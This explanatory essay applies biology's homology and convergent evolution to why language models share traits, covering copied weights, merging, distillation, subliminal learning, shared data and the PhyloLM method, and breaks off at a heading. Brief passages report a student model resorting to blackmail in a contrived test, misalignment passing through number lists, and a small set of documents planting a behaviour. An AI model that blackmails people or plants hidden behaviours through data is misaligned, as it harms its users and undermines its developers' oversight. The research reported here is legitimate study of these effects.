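# Homology and Convergent Evolution as Explanations of Similar Traits in Language Models

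## Shared ancestry and convergence in biology

Biologists mainly explain similar traits in different species by homology or convergent evolution. Homologous traits were inherited from a common ancestor, while convergent traits evolved separately in each lineage, usually because the lineages faced similar conditions. Some AI researchers now use these ideas to study large language models.

Suppose two language models from different companies are given the same moral dilemmas, and both mostly rank honesty above loyalty. One company may have built its model from a copy of the other's, and the preference may have come with it. Or each company may have built its model from scratch, and the same preference arose because they trained their models in similar ways. The answers could look identical in either case, but the two explanations support different predictions. A preference that keeps arising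 independently might well appear in the next model someone builds from scratch, while a copied one gives little reason to expect that. Biologists have worked on the equivalent problem since before Darwin.

### From Owen's "same organ" to common descent

The anatomist Richard Owen introduced the term "homologue" in 1843, according to *Homologous vs. homocratic neurons* (2023). He defined it as "the same organ in different animals under every variety of form and ...". An "analogue" was a part that did the same job in another animal, whatever its structure. Owen considered two organs the same if both matched the same part of an archetype, an ideal plan of the group that the anatomist worked out by comparing its members. His definition did not refer to a common ancestor.

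Charles Darwin replaced the archetype with a real ancestral animal. In *On the Origin of Species* (1859), he compared the human hand, the mole's paw, the horse's leg, the porpoise's paddle and the bat's wing. These limbs grasp, dig, run, swim and fly, yet they contain similar bones in the same relative positions. Darwin argued that descent could explain this similarity but usefulness alone could not, since flying does not require the bones of a digging paw. If an early progenitor had limbs on this plan, natural selection might lengthen one bone and flatten another, but it would have little tendency to rearrange them. In 1859 Darwin wrote of the progenitor of all mammals, and by the 1872 text, available at Darwin Online, he included birds and reptiles as well. Homology in this sense is similarity between descendants that is explained by a trait of their common ancestor.

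In *On the use of the term Homology in modern Zoology* (1870), the zoologist E. Ray Lankester complained that his colleagues had accepted Darwin's theory but still used Owen's term "homology" as they had before. They called parts homologous even when no common ancestor could have had them. Birds and mammals both have four-chambered hearts, but Lankester thought that their common ancestor's heart probably had only three chambers, one of them a ventricle. The ventricles of the two groups, taken as a whole, therefore derive from the same ancestral structure, but the right ventricle arose separately in each group. He proposed "homogeny" for resemblance through descent and "homoplasy" for close resemblance with any other origin. Darwin adopted the distinction, using the heart as his example, in the 1872 edition of *The Origin of Species* (available at Darwin Online). Biologists now use "homology"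 for what Lankester called "homogeny", and they still use "homoplasy".

Lankester also used an example from outside biology. Two peoples who have never met may each devise a similar stone axe or canoe because they face the same needs, and that resemblance is homoplastic. If one people then improves its axe and the pattern spreads among its branches with small changes, the later axes resemble each other through descent, which here means copying an existing axe rather than genetic inheritance.

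### Convergence, parallelism and reversal

Homoplasy is any similarity that species did not inherit from a common ancestor, and it arises in several ways. In convergence, lineages that start out different become alike. The distant ancestors of sharks and dolphins looked very different, but both lineages had to swim fast and efficiently, and both evolved much the same streamlined body. In parallelism, lineages that start from a similar condition make the same change independently. In reversal, a lineage returns to an older state. Whales have internal testicles, as the earliest mammals did, although the whales' more recent ancestors probably had external ones.

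Biologists disagree about how to distinguish convergence from parallelism. Some do it by how similar the ancestors were. Others look at whether the two lineages used the same genes or the same developmental pathway, and a few doubt that any criterion works and call all such cases convergence. They all agree on asking whether the common ancestor had the trait, and for most purposes that question matters more than the dispute.

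Genetics has complicated even that question. Squid and vertebrates both have camera eyes, in which a lens focuses an image onto a retina. McCune and Schimenti (2012), in *Using Genetic Networks and Homology to Understand the Evolution of Phenotypic Traits*, explain that these eyes are not homologous because the common ancestor of molluscs and vertebrates had no camera eye, and the two kinds differ in structure and development. Yet a gene named *Pax6* helps to build both. The gene is older than the common ancestor, and each lineage came to use it in building its own eyes. *Pax6* is therefore homologous in squid and vertebrates even though their eyes are not. Another old gene, *Distal-less*, helps to make butterfly eyespots, the tube feet of starfish and the limbs of four-footed animals, which are clearly different organs.

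Deep homology occurs when structures that evolved separately depend on genetic machinery inherited from a common ancestor. The term goes back to *Fossils, genes and the evolution of animal limbs* (Shubin, Tabin and Carroll, 1997). Deep homology makes it harder to treat convergence as evidence of environmental pressures, because lineages that begin with the same building blocks may owe much of their similarity to those blocks. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* (2026) describes the usual explanation of deep homology, which is that the lineages modified complexity they already shared rather than evolving similar traits from scratch under common constraints.

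### Bats, birds and the level of description

The wings of birds and bats are the textbook case. Both contain the same long arm bones, the humerus, radius and ulna, which were also in the forelimb of their last common ancestor. But that ancestor did not fly. The bat's wing evolved as skin stretched across four very long fingers, while in birds most of the hand fused and feathers attached to the forearm and what remained of the hand.

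McCune and Schimenti require every statement of homology to name both the trait and the group across which it holds, so the question "are these wings homologous?" is incomplete. Bird and bat wings are homologous as forelimbs of tetrapods, the four-limbed vertebrates, but not as wings at any level. Dragonfly and butterfly wings are homologous as wings because both insects inherited them from a common winged ancestor.

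A behaviour can also be convergent while the mechanisms behind it are homologous. Songbirds and humans both learn complex vocal patterns by imitation, and the ability evolved separately in the two lineages, but *Four principles of bio-musicology* (2015) points to the gene *FOXP2* and to homologous neural mechanisms that play a part in both. Comparisons of language models similarly need to specify what the models share. Two models may both value honesty highly, for example, but weigh it quite differently against kindness.

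### How biologists decide

The oldest evidence for homology is resemblance in detail and position. Étienne Geoffroy Saint-Hilaire, a French zoologist of the generation before Darwin, observed that homologous parts can differ almost without limit in size and shape but stay connected in the same order. The forearm, for example, never sits above the upper arm. Details that serve no common purpose are especially strong evidence, and Darwin added an example in 1872. Kangaroos bound across plains, koalas climb, and bandicoots dig for insects and roots, yet in all of them the second and third toes of the hind feet are very thin and share a single sheath of skin. American opossums live much as some of these Australian marsupials do but have ordinary feet, so the unusual toes reflect shared ancestry rather than way of life.

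Resemblance can still mislead. In 1982 the British palaeontologist Colin Patterson set out three tests that a claim of homology has to pass.

The similarity test requires the two structures to match in position, composition or development. The conjunction test rules out homology if a single animal has both structures at once. An animal with both arms and feathered wings, for example, would refute the idea that a bird's wing is a modified arm. In the congruence test, biologists check the claim of homology against other traits. If bats and birds had inherited their wings from a winged ancestor, many other inherited traits should also group bats with birds.

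Patterson then used the tests to distinguish homology from the alternatives. Homology passes every test. Convergence fails on congruence and, when examined closely enough, on similarity. Parallelism fails only on congruence, so comparing the two structures cannot reveal it, however closely they are examined. Hejnol and Lowe (2015), in *Embracing the comparative approach*, accordingly treat similarity as only a first step. A close resemblance makes a trait a "potential" homology, and the trait keeps that status only if it also fits a phylogeny, the history of descent among the species, usually drawn as a tree.

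Not every inherited trait helps to build that tree. Mice and bats both have backbones, but so do crocodiles, so this retained ancestral trait gives no reason to place mice closer to bats than to crocodiles. Mice and bats also have hair, which crocodiles, frogs and fish lack, so hair presumably arose in an ancestor of the mammals after their line had split from that of the reptiles. Biologists call such a shared derived trait a synapomorphy, and only traits of this kind mark out a branch. Whether a trait counts as derived depends on the group in question. Hair is derived for mammals among the vertebrates, but it is ancestral within the mammals, where it cannot show whether a mouse is closer to a bat or to a horse. McCune and Schimenti credit Patterson with the insight that every homology is a synapomorphy at some level of the tree, as the backbone is for the vertebrates.

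When traits support different trees, the simplest way to choose among them is parsimony, which means preferring the tree that requires the fewest changes. For example, a bird, a crocodile, a bat and a mouse can be paired off in three ways. Frogs and fish lack wings, hair, milk and the three small bones of the mammalian middle ear, so we can reasonably assume that the common ancestor of the four species lacked them too.

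| Trait | Bird + crocodile, bat + mouse | Bird + bat, crocodile + mouse | Bird + mouse, bat + crocodile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wings (bird, bat) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Hair (bat, mouse) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Milk (bat, mouse) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three middle-ear bones (bat, mouse) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Total changes | 5 | 7 | 8 |

If the bird is grouped with the crocodile, hair needs only one origin, on the branch leading to the bat and the mouse, while wings need two, one on the way to the bird and one on the way to the bat. A winged common ancestor would require three changes, because wings would arise once and then disappear in both the crocodile and the mouse. Grouping the bird with the bat removes one origin of wings but adds an origin for each of the other three traits. The first tree is the better explanation because it requires five changes in total instead of seven, and on that tree the wings are homoplasy.

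Whether biologists judge that two species inherited their wings from a common ancestor or evolved them separately depends on the evolutionary tree as much as on the wings themselves. Hejnol and Lowe repeat a question from the biologist Mário de Pinna, who asked what biologists would conclude if bats turned out to be the closest relatives of birds. They would probably conclude that the common ancestor of the two had wings, even though the anatomy of both animals would be the same as before. This is one reason to build the tree from evidence other than the disputed trait, and for living species that evidence is now mostly DNA.

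A more accurate evolutionary tree can show that a trait two species share was not inherited from their common ancestor. The brains of flies and mice each have three main parts, and related genes switch on in a similar order from front to back in both. A fly gene can partly make up for the loss of its counterpart in a mouse embryo. Many biologists concluded that the common ancestor of flies and mice already had a three-part brain. Hejnol and Lowe compared that idea with newer trees of the moulting animals, the large group that includes insects. Several of the early branches consist of worms whose brain is an undivided ring around the gut, and the ancestor of the whole group most likely had such a ring too. If those trees are correct, the three-part brain evolved separately in the fly's line and the mouse's. The genes are still homologous, and the acorn worm, which has no brain, expresses much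 the same set in nearly the same order along its body.

Parsimony tends to undercount changes, and in 1978 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein showed that under some conditions it produces the wrong tree however much data one collects. This usually happens when some lineages change quickly. They acquire the same changes by chance, and parsimony then wrongly groups them as close relatives. Statistical methods that model how traits change along the branches avoid some of these errors, but they require assumptions about the rate and manner of change.

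### Common is not the same as convergent

Cattle, sheep, goats, deer, antelopes and giraffes all have hooves because they descend from a hoofed ancestor. Although there are about two hundred such species, they count as only one origin of hooves. Their success shows that hooves are no great handicap, but only separate origins could show that selection would produce hooves again in a lineage that lacked them. Whether horses are a second case depends on whether the ancestor they share with cattle already had hooves, and we can't determine that by comparing the feet of living species.

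Separate origins of a trait carry more weight as evidence than inheritance from a common ancestor because each is a new trial, but the trials are never fully independent. Lankester attributed homoplasy to similar forces "operating on similar materials", and the materials matter as well as the forces. Sharks and dolphins converged from different starting points, but both were vertebrates, with a backbone and muscles along it to power a tail. Jellyfish and lobsters are subject to the same hydrodynamics in the same sea, yet they have not come to look like dolphins. Selection for a streamlined shape acts on animals that already have roughly the right body plan, which sharks and dolphins share through homology.

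Biologists have long disagreed about how far such pressures determine the course of evolution. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that if the history of life were replayed, it might well turn out quite differently. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, thinks that physical and environmental limits would lead it back to many of the same solutions, including intelligence. The resemblance between sharks and dolphins doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is good evidence about fast-swimming vertebrates but weaker evidence about organisms with a different starting point.

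### Weights, pretraining and post-training

Ancestry among language models has a concrete meaning, because developers can copy a model exactly. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. Developers usually begin pretraining with random weights. The training program feeds in text, compares the model's prediction with the word or piece of a word that actually follows, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that continuation more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words from web pages, books and computer code. The resulting base model can continue almost any text, but it is an awkward assistant because it may well follow a question with a list of further questions.

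Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers typically train it first on examples of good answers. They then have it write its own answers, score these with a reward model trained to rate answers as people would, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is usually a base model with further training. Fine-tuning is the broader term for continuing to train an existing model, often on a small, specialised set of texts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can do it, and several companies publish the weights of their models.

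A developer who fine-tunes a published model starts with everything the earlier training put into the weights. A lineage is a chain of models in which each starts from the weights of the one before. Two assistants that different companies made from one base model share an ancestor in nearly the sense that two species do. Models that started from separate sets of random weights share no ancestor, although they may still have learned from the same web pages or from each other's answers. A model family is a set of models that one developer releases under one name, but its members may not share an ancestor, because the developer may pretrain the next version from new random weights and keep the name.

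## How language models come to resemble one another

Language models can share a trait because developers copied weights from one model to another, which is the counterpart of biological descent. A model can acquire a trait by training on another model's answers, much as bacteria take up genes from neighbours that need not be relatives, a process called horizontal gene transfer. Similar training may produce the same trait separately in unrelated models, as in convergent evolution. Models may also share a trait because their developers used the same text, human ratings or written rules. This case is harder to classify because biology has no exact equivalent. Developers can also merge two models into one, which resembles hybridisation.

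| Route | Counterpart in biology | What the model receives | Trace | Change that should remove the similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | Descent | Everything earlier training put into the weights | Weights that match in detail | Start from a different base model |
| Merging | Hybridisation | A mixture of the parents' weights | Weights that partly match each parent | Merge again without one parent |
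| Another model's outputs | Horizontal gene transfer | Whatever the student learns from the teacher's answers | Similar behaviour without matching weights | Replace the teacher |
| Shared text, labels or written rules | No exact counterpart | Whatever both models learn from the source | The source's errors and quirks in both models | Train one model on a different source |
| Similar training pressures alone | Convergence | Nothing from the other model or a common source | The same trait despite separate weights, teachers and sources | Change the pressure |

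The remedies in the last column can also serve as experiments. If two models stop sharing a trait when one is rebuilt from a different base model, the old base model supplied the trait or something the trait depends on. If they still share it, some other route can produce it. Several routes are often possible at once. For example, a company might fine-tune a published base model on answers from a rival's assistant and also write rules much like the rival's.

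### Copied weights

Copying is very common among published models. By 2026, Hugging Face, the main public repository, had passed three million models, most of them derived from a few base models (Gilestro, 2026, *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*). A copy inherits everything in the original's weights, including traits that nobody has tested for. Post-training then changes some of these traits and adds others, so not all similarities between two assistants with the same base model come from that model. For example, if a base model answers medical questions and two companies each train it to decline them, the refusals in both assistants come from post-training.

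Copied weights also match in ways that have no effect on behaviour. Each layer of a network contains many small computing units. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network does. A network with *d* hidden layers of *n* units each therefore has (*n*!)^*d* equivalent arrangements, or about 13 trillion for just two layers of ten units. Two networks that start from separate random weights are very unlikely to end up with the same arrangement, whereas fine-tuning mostly preserves a network's original arrangement. A matching order is therefore evidence of shared ancestry, as joined toes are in kangaroos and koalas.

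Matching weights show that two models are related, but not that a particular trait came with the weights. To test that, researchers can check whether the base model already had the trait, or apply the same post-training to a different base model and see whether the trait disappears. Experiments on reward models use the second approach.

### Merging models

Merging gives a model more than one parent. In the simplest version, a developer averages the corresponding weights of two fine-tuned copies of one base model, without further training. *Model Merging* (2026) describes combining a version of Mistral-7B specialised for mathematics in English with versions that other developers had adapted to particular languages. The merged models solved mathematical problems in Romanian, Dutch, German and Japanese, with accuracy 10–20% higher than either parent's.

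Averaging the weights of models that do not share a base usually produces a model that works badly. For example, one unit in model A might respond to dates and the next to French, while model B has them the other way round. Averaging the two models gives two units that each respond partly to dates and partly to French, and this happens throughout the network. Fine-tuned copies of one base model mostly avoid this problem because their units are still in the same order.

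They also remain close together. Loss measures how badly a model performs on its training task, and if A and B stand for the two parents' lists of weights, Song and Zheng give this limit on how much worse the average can be:

loss(½(A + B)) − ½[loss(A) + loss(B)] ≤ (C/8) × ‖A − B‖²

Here ‖A − B‖ is the distance between the two lists, and C is an upper bound on how sharply the loss curves. When fine-tuning has moved each parent only a little, the right-hand side is small, so the merged model cannot be much worse than its parents. For unrelated models, the distance is usually so large that the formula guarantees almost nothing. Developers can sometimes still merge unrelated models by first matching up the units that do similar work.

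Animals likewise hybridise mainly with close relatives, and even related lineages can lose the ability. Gilestro compares this loss with experiments in which models stopped merging successfully when they had learned conflicting conventions, though models that had merely drifted apart could still merge. A merged model may inherit a trait from either parent. A family tree with one parent per model cannot show this, so some researchers draw networks instead. This mostly affects open and specialised models, and *Model Merging* rates the technique as less relevant to the largest general-purpose models.

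### Training on another model's outputs

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student's weights need not come from the teacher, so the two models may be unrelated. The practice is widespread. Gilestro cites documented cases in which models wrote over 98% of the data for a leading developer's alignment training, the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as intended.

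Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* separates the teacher's influence from that of the prompts and the student's weights. The researchers trained a student, the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash, on 10,000 prompts that the developers of another model, Olmo 3, had used. They kept the prompts the same and varied the source of the answers. When a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the answers, the student often doubted that the year was really 2026, and it resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Neither trait persisted when the student trained on the answers that came with the Olmo prompts. The student started with the same weights in both cases, so the difference came from the answers. A third trait, expressing distress after users repeatedly called its answers wrong, depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

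The researchers then tried to remove the traits. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, at least one of the answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers with Olmo's in just those cases stopped the student from doubting the year, but deleting the same cases had almost no effect. The results for blackmail were similar, with 540 cases that involved role-play. Apparently the remaining Gemini answers were still enough to pass on each trait. This is why the table lists replacing the teacher rather than filtering its answers.

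Distillation differs from gene transfer in that a bacterium takes up the gene itself, while a student model has to learn the trait again and may end up with more or less of it than its teacher. In the Google DeepMind experiment, students doubted the date less than their teachers did but were more prone to blackmail.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported "subliminal learning", in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to that trait. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then discarded any reply that contained more than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest, without showing it the instruction about owls.

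*Nature* published the work in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Both teacher and student were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Students also picked up the preference from the teacher's computer code, and a student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher began to produce harmful answers. Traits transferred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

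Some of the same researchers later found this dependence when the trait was a skill. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters and then had it answer unrelated requests. They removed anything about counting or spelling and trained students on the rest. In the strongest case, a student with the same base model as the teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved from 27.3% to 59.8% accuracy. A student with a different base model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, reached only 9.5%, about the same as the 9.3% of a control student whose teacher was not trained to count. Direct training raised Nemotron's accuracy to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

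However, a shared base model isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small models whose pretraining they could compare in detail. They measured the probability each student gave the teacher's favourite animal, and counted the students that gave it a higher probability than every control did. The controls had trained on numbers from a model with no added preference. The results below are for Pythia models with 160 million weights, all trained on the same text.

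| What teacher and student had in common | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial random weights, but not the order of the text | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the text, but not the initial random weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Pairs that shared only their initial random weights, and not the order of the text, still did much better than pairs with different initial weights. Their last common ancestor was therefore a set of untrained, random weights. The pattern was less clear in a second family, OLMo, where sharing the pretraining text helped slightly more than sharing the initial weights. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, instead of on finished lists of numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.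 Shared descent therefore makes subliminal learning much easier in some settings but little different in others.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an explanation for why descent matters. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, called activations, and an instruction to love cats shifts these in a consistent direction. The researchers added this shift by hand, without the instruction, and the number sequences the teacher generated still passed on the preference. The transfer nearly vanished when they kept the instruction but removed the shift.

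The shift makes the model more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. It also slightly changes which numbers the model writes, in a way that depends on accidents of that model's weights. Fine-tuning a student that starts with the same weights to reproduce those numbers gives it much the same shift, including the preference for cats. In a model with different weights, the direction for "cat" is linked to different numbers, so training on the same numbers doesn't shift it towards cats. Blank and colleagues found, for instance, that shifts taken from an OLMo model made that model worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher.

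Two further experiments suggest that the links are accidental. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that transfer became stronger when researchers added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained models on random numbers and changed the models' reported favourite animal by choosing which numbers to leave out of the training signal. The numbers that worked best differed between models, even between those trained with the same recipe from different random starts.

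Subliminal learning therefore mixes transfer with descent. The student's preference for owls counts as transferred similarity because it came through the teacher's outputs and was absent from the base model. But the student could learn it from numbers mainly because both models had inherited the same accidental links between numbers and owls. Deep homology, as in the eyes of squid and vertebrates, similarly involves a trait that was not itself inherited but depends on something that was. This mixture complicates comparisons between models, because inherited traits usually make close relatives resemble each other more than distant ones, and a trait that passes most easily between relatives could produce the same pattern. Testing the base model for the trait helps distinguish inheritance from transfer.

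It is still unclear how often this happens outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect can depend heavily on the wording around a question. They trained one student with an opening instruction that identified it as ChatGPT. When tested with the same instruction, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about favourite animals, but in only 0.9% when the instruction identified it as Qwen. They also argued that the effect is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

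Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. After training on about 25,800 number lists, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when the researchers used far more data, so the add-on makes transfer easier but isn't essential to it.

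### Shared text, labels and written rules

Shared training data is the hardest case to classify. Suppose two companies pretrain models on mostly the same web pages, starting from separate random weights, and both models rank honesty above loyalty. Neither company copied the other's weights or trained on the other model's answers. The agreement is inherited if we regard the web pages as a common ancestor, and convergent if we regard them as a shared environment.

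The pages that two models are both trained on could be inherited material. They existed before either model, they contain people's opinions about honesty, and training carries some of those opinions into both models. A value learned from text has a history like that of Lankester's copied axes. On this view, the agreement has a single origin, however many models show it. That seems right for errors. If fifty models repeat the same misprint from an encyclopedia, they did not each make the mistake independently.

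If shared training data counted as common ancestry, nearly every language model would be related to every other, because most developers draw on the same web. "Inherited" would then describe similarities between two assistants made from one base model as well as similarities between two models that share only training data. Pretraining a model again on the same data from new random weights would remove the similarities that come from copied weights but leave those that come from the data.

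The web pages that models train on could instead be an environment. Sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately because both swim in water. A model doesn't simply copy its training text, either. Web pages both praise and mock loyalty, and an assistant's attitude toward it depends partly on how the developer trains it. If text is an environment, models' agreement about honesty is convergence, and each model counts as a separate trial.

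These trials are much less independent than they look. Sea animals became streamlined without any instructions to follow, but language models learn from web text that often says honesty is important. A hundred models may agree about honesty only because they all learned from those statements.

Learned birdsong is a better comparison than genes or water for similarity that comes from shared training text. Bullfinches and starlings can both learn to whistle human tunes. If one of each learns the same tune from the same person, the tune came from that person, not from a common ancestor or from evolution under similar conditions. The person could also have taught one of them a different tune. Treating shared-source similarity as a separate category helps researchers remember that different text could likewise have produced different traits. To test for it, researchers would keep the training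 method the same and change the text. Similarity that disappears came from the shared text, and similarity that persists is a candidate for convergence.

Such a test requires texts that are independent with respect to the trait, and even a small overlap could spoil it. Gilestro cites work in which about 250 documents were enough to install a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, even though the larger models trained on twenty times as much text. A value is probably harder to install than one rare behaviour, but the result shows that models can learn the same thing from two enormous collections of text that have little in common.

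Some evidence suggests that models share errors because they learned from human writing. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, summarises a companion study in which GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated probabilities for 568 forecasting questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had a correlation of 0.77. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because competent forecasters tend to be wrong together when an event surprises everyone. Stronger evidence is that the models overestimated and underestimated probabilities on the same kinds of topic as human forecasters had before ChatGPT existed. Spiro concludes that the models acquired these biases from human-written training data, although the match doesn't rule out that some of them also learned from each other's outputs.

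The same reasoning applies to labels and written rules. If two companies train their reward models on the same public set of human ratings, both assistants may reflect those raters' tastes, and new ratings from other people should make the assistants less alike. If both companies adopt the same written principles, changing the principles for one model should also make them less alike.

### Similar training pressures alone

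Models converge independently when they come to share a trait without copied weights, transferred outputs or a common source for it. For example, several companies might collect their own ratings from different people, and each group of raters might happen to prefer confident answers. Every company's assistant might then learn to sound more certain than it should. Penalising confident mistakes should remove the habit, but replacing one company's raters would not if the new raters had the same preference. The boundary between convergence and similarity from a shared source is unclear here, because people who have never met may have similar tastes due to upbringing or culture.

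It can also be hard to tell which part of training exerts the pressure. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring answers, seems to contribute less. In Gemini, such traits therefore probably originate more in the texts and example answers than in the rewards. The paper does not extend this finding to other model families.

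### Features that engineers design

Some similarities between models come from their architecture, the arrangement of computations that the weights control, which engineers choose before training begins. Spiro catalogued 14 architectural traits that had each been invented three to five times by different research groups. Attention, which lets a model give more weight to some parts of its input than to others, was invented five times. So were gating, which controls how much of a signal passes through, and normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. Under a stricter rule that counted inventions as separate only if they came from different fields of application and had no authors in common, these three traits still had four origins each.

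Spiro raises the main objection to calling this convergent evolution, which is that machine-learning researchers, unlike biological lineages, communicate. They read papers from other fields and attend the same conferences. An idea can therefore reach a second group without any overlap in authors, so the counts are upper limits. Very few AI researchers are as isolated as the canoe-builders in Lankester's example.

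Even truly independent inventions would be evidence of what engineers find useful, not of which values training tends to produce. But architecture does affect how we should interpret convergence. Most large language models are transformers, and this shared design may shape their traits as the vertebrate body shapes those of sharks and dolphins. A trait that keeps arising in transformers may not arise in a model with a very different design.

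Developers can design values too. If two companies each decide that their assistants must not help anyone build a weapon, and train them accordingly, the assistants will share that value because the companies made the same decision. Explaining the similarity then means explaining how the companies reached that decision. They may have copied each other, followed the same law or responded separately to the same danger.

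## Building a family tree from model outputs with PhyloLM

Developers of open models often name the base model they started from, but nobody verifies most of these labels, and companies that keep their weights private may disclose nothing. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) therefore uses short texts written by models to try to infer which ones are related. The method comes from population genetics, where researchers use it to work out how human groups or cattle breeds split from one another.

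### Models as populations

Genes come in variants called alleles, and populations differ in how common each allele is. For example, one allele might make up three quarters of the copies of a gene in one herd of cattle and half in another. Herds that separated recently usually have similar proportions for most genes, so geneticists estimate how closely herds are related by comparing these proportions across many genes.

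PhyloLM treats a language model as a herd, each prompt as a gene, and each continuation of the prompt as an allele. The same prompt can have different continuations because the model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a probability, and a program then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Drawing 32 continuations of the same prompt is like testing one gene in 32 animals from the herd.

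The analogy is loose because prompts are less independent than genes. Genes on different chromosomes pass to offspring largely independently, so each one adds new evidence about a herd's history. But one round of fine-tuning might teach a model to begin every answer with "To solve this", which would change its continuations of many prompts at once.

### From prompts to alleles

Many prompts are useless for telling models apart. Some are too predictable, such as Yax and colleagues' example "May the force be with", which every model completes with "you". Others can be so open that no two models ever continue them in the same way, which makes all models look equally unrelated. The useful prompts lie between these extremes.

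The researchers took their prompts from OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical text from the web, and MBXP, a collection of programming problems with solutions. They picked lines at random and cut each off at a random point between its 20th and 100th character. One math prompt was "# Math Help - 2-norm of a ma". Llama 1 7B, an open model from Meta, continued it with "xtri", apparently the start of a misspelled "matrix", while its successor Llama 2 7B began a new heading.

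They chose recent collections, hoping the models had not trained on them. That seems optimistic for the math prompts, because their text comes from ordinary web pages. One prompt reads "Thank you for visiting nature", evidently the start of a standard notice on the website of the journal *Nature*. Models trained on many of the same pages may continue such prompts in the same way from memory.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. After "The president of the US is Joe", one model might produce "Biden" as a single token and another might produce "Bi" and then "den". Comparing first tokens would count these as different alleles, so PhyloLM has each model generate at least four tokens and keeps only the first four characters, which are "Bide" in both cases. This rule makes almost any two models comparable, but it is crude, since it treats "interesting" and "international" as the same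 allele and "can't" and "cannot" as different ones.

### Measuring similarity

Once the program has counted how often each model gives each continuation, it compares the models two at a time with a formula from the geneticist Masatoshi Nei. If P_A(c|p) is the share of model A's samples in which it continued prompt p with c, the similarity between models A and B is:

S(A, B) = Σ P_A(c|p) × P_B(c|p) ÷ √[Σ P_A(c|p)² × Σ P_B(c|p)²]

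Each sum runs over all prompts and all continuations. S equals 1 if the two models have the same proportions on every prompt, and 0 if they never produce the same continuation. The distance between the models is D = −log S, where log is the natural logarithm.

Suppose two prompts each have two possible continuations. Model A gives the continuations probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 on the first prompt and 1 and 0 on the second. Model B gives 0.5 and 0.5 on both.

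- The top of the fraction is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 1.
- A's squares add up to 0.5625 + 0.0625 + 1 + 0 = 1.625.
- B's squares add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1.
- S is therefore 1 ÷ √1.625, or about 0.78, and D is about 0.24.

The formula sums over all the prompts before dividing, so prompts with predictable continuations get more weight. In the example, the second prompt, where A's output is certain, contributes 1 of the 1.625.

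The logarithm comes from biology. If mutation reduces the similarity between two separated populations by the same percentage each generation, −log S grows by the same amount each generation, so D is proportional to the time since they split. Language models don't change at a steady rate. A week of intensive fine-tuning can alter a model's outputs more than a year of minor updates, so a large D doesn't mean that two models separated long ago.

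### How many prompts and samples

More prompts and samples give a better estimate but take more compute. To choose how many to use, Yax and colleagues tested sets of 16 to 256 prompts, with 8 to 128 samples per prompt, on five small OpenAI models. They repeated each test with eight separate sets of prompts and compared the results with a reference that used 2,048 prompts and 128 samples per prompt.

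The number of prompts mainly determined how much the results varied from one set of prompts to another. The number of samples barely affected this variation, but with too few samples, the results consistently and wrongly showed all the models as unrelated.

For example, two identical models that each give 20 continuations an equal chance on every prompt have a true similarity of 1. With one sample per prompt, they produce the same continuation only one time in 20, so the formula gives an S of about 0.05 and a D of about 3. S rises to about 0.63 with 32 samples and about 0.87 with 128. Random variation in the samples increases the denominator of the formula but not, on average, the numerator. Using more prompts makes the estimate of S more stable, but it remains too low.

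The error is much smaller when each prompt has only a few likely continuations, which seems to be usual in practice. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) found a PhyloLM distance of only 0.04 between a model and a copy with lower-precision weights.

Yax and colleagues chose 128 prompts with 32 samples each, or 4,096 queries per model. The queries average about 20 tokens. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, takes about 14,000 queries of about 70 tokens each, so PhyloLM needs roughly a tenth as many tokens.

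### Joining the models into a tree

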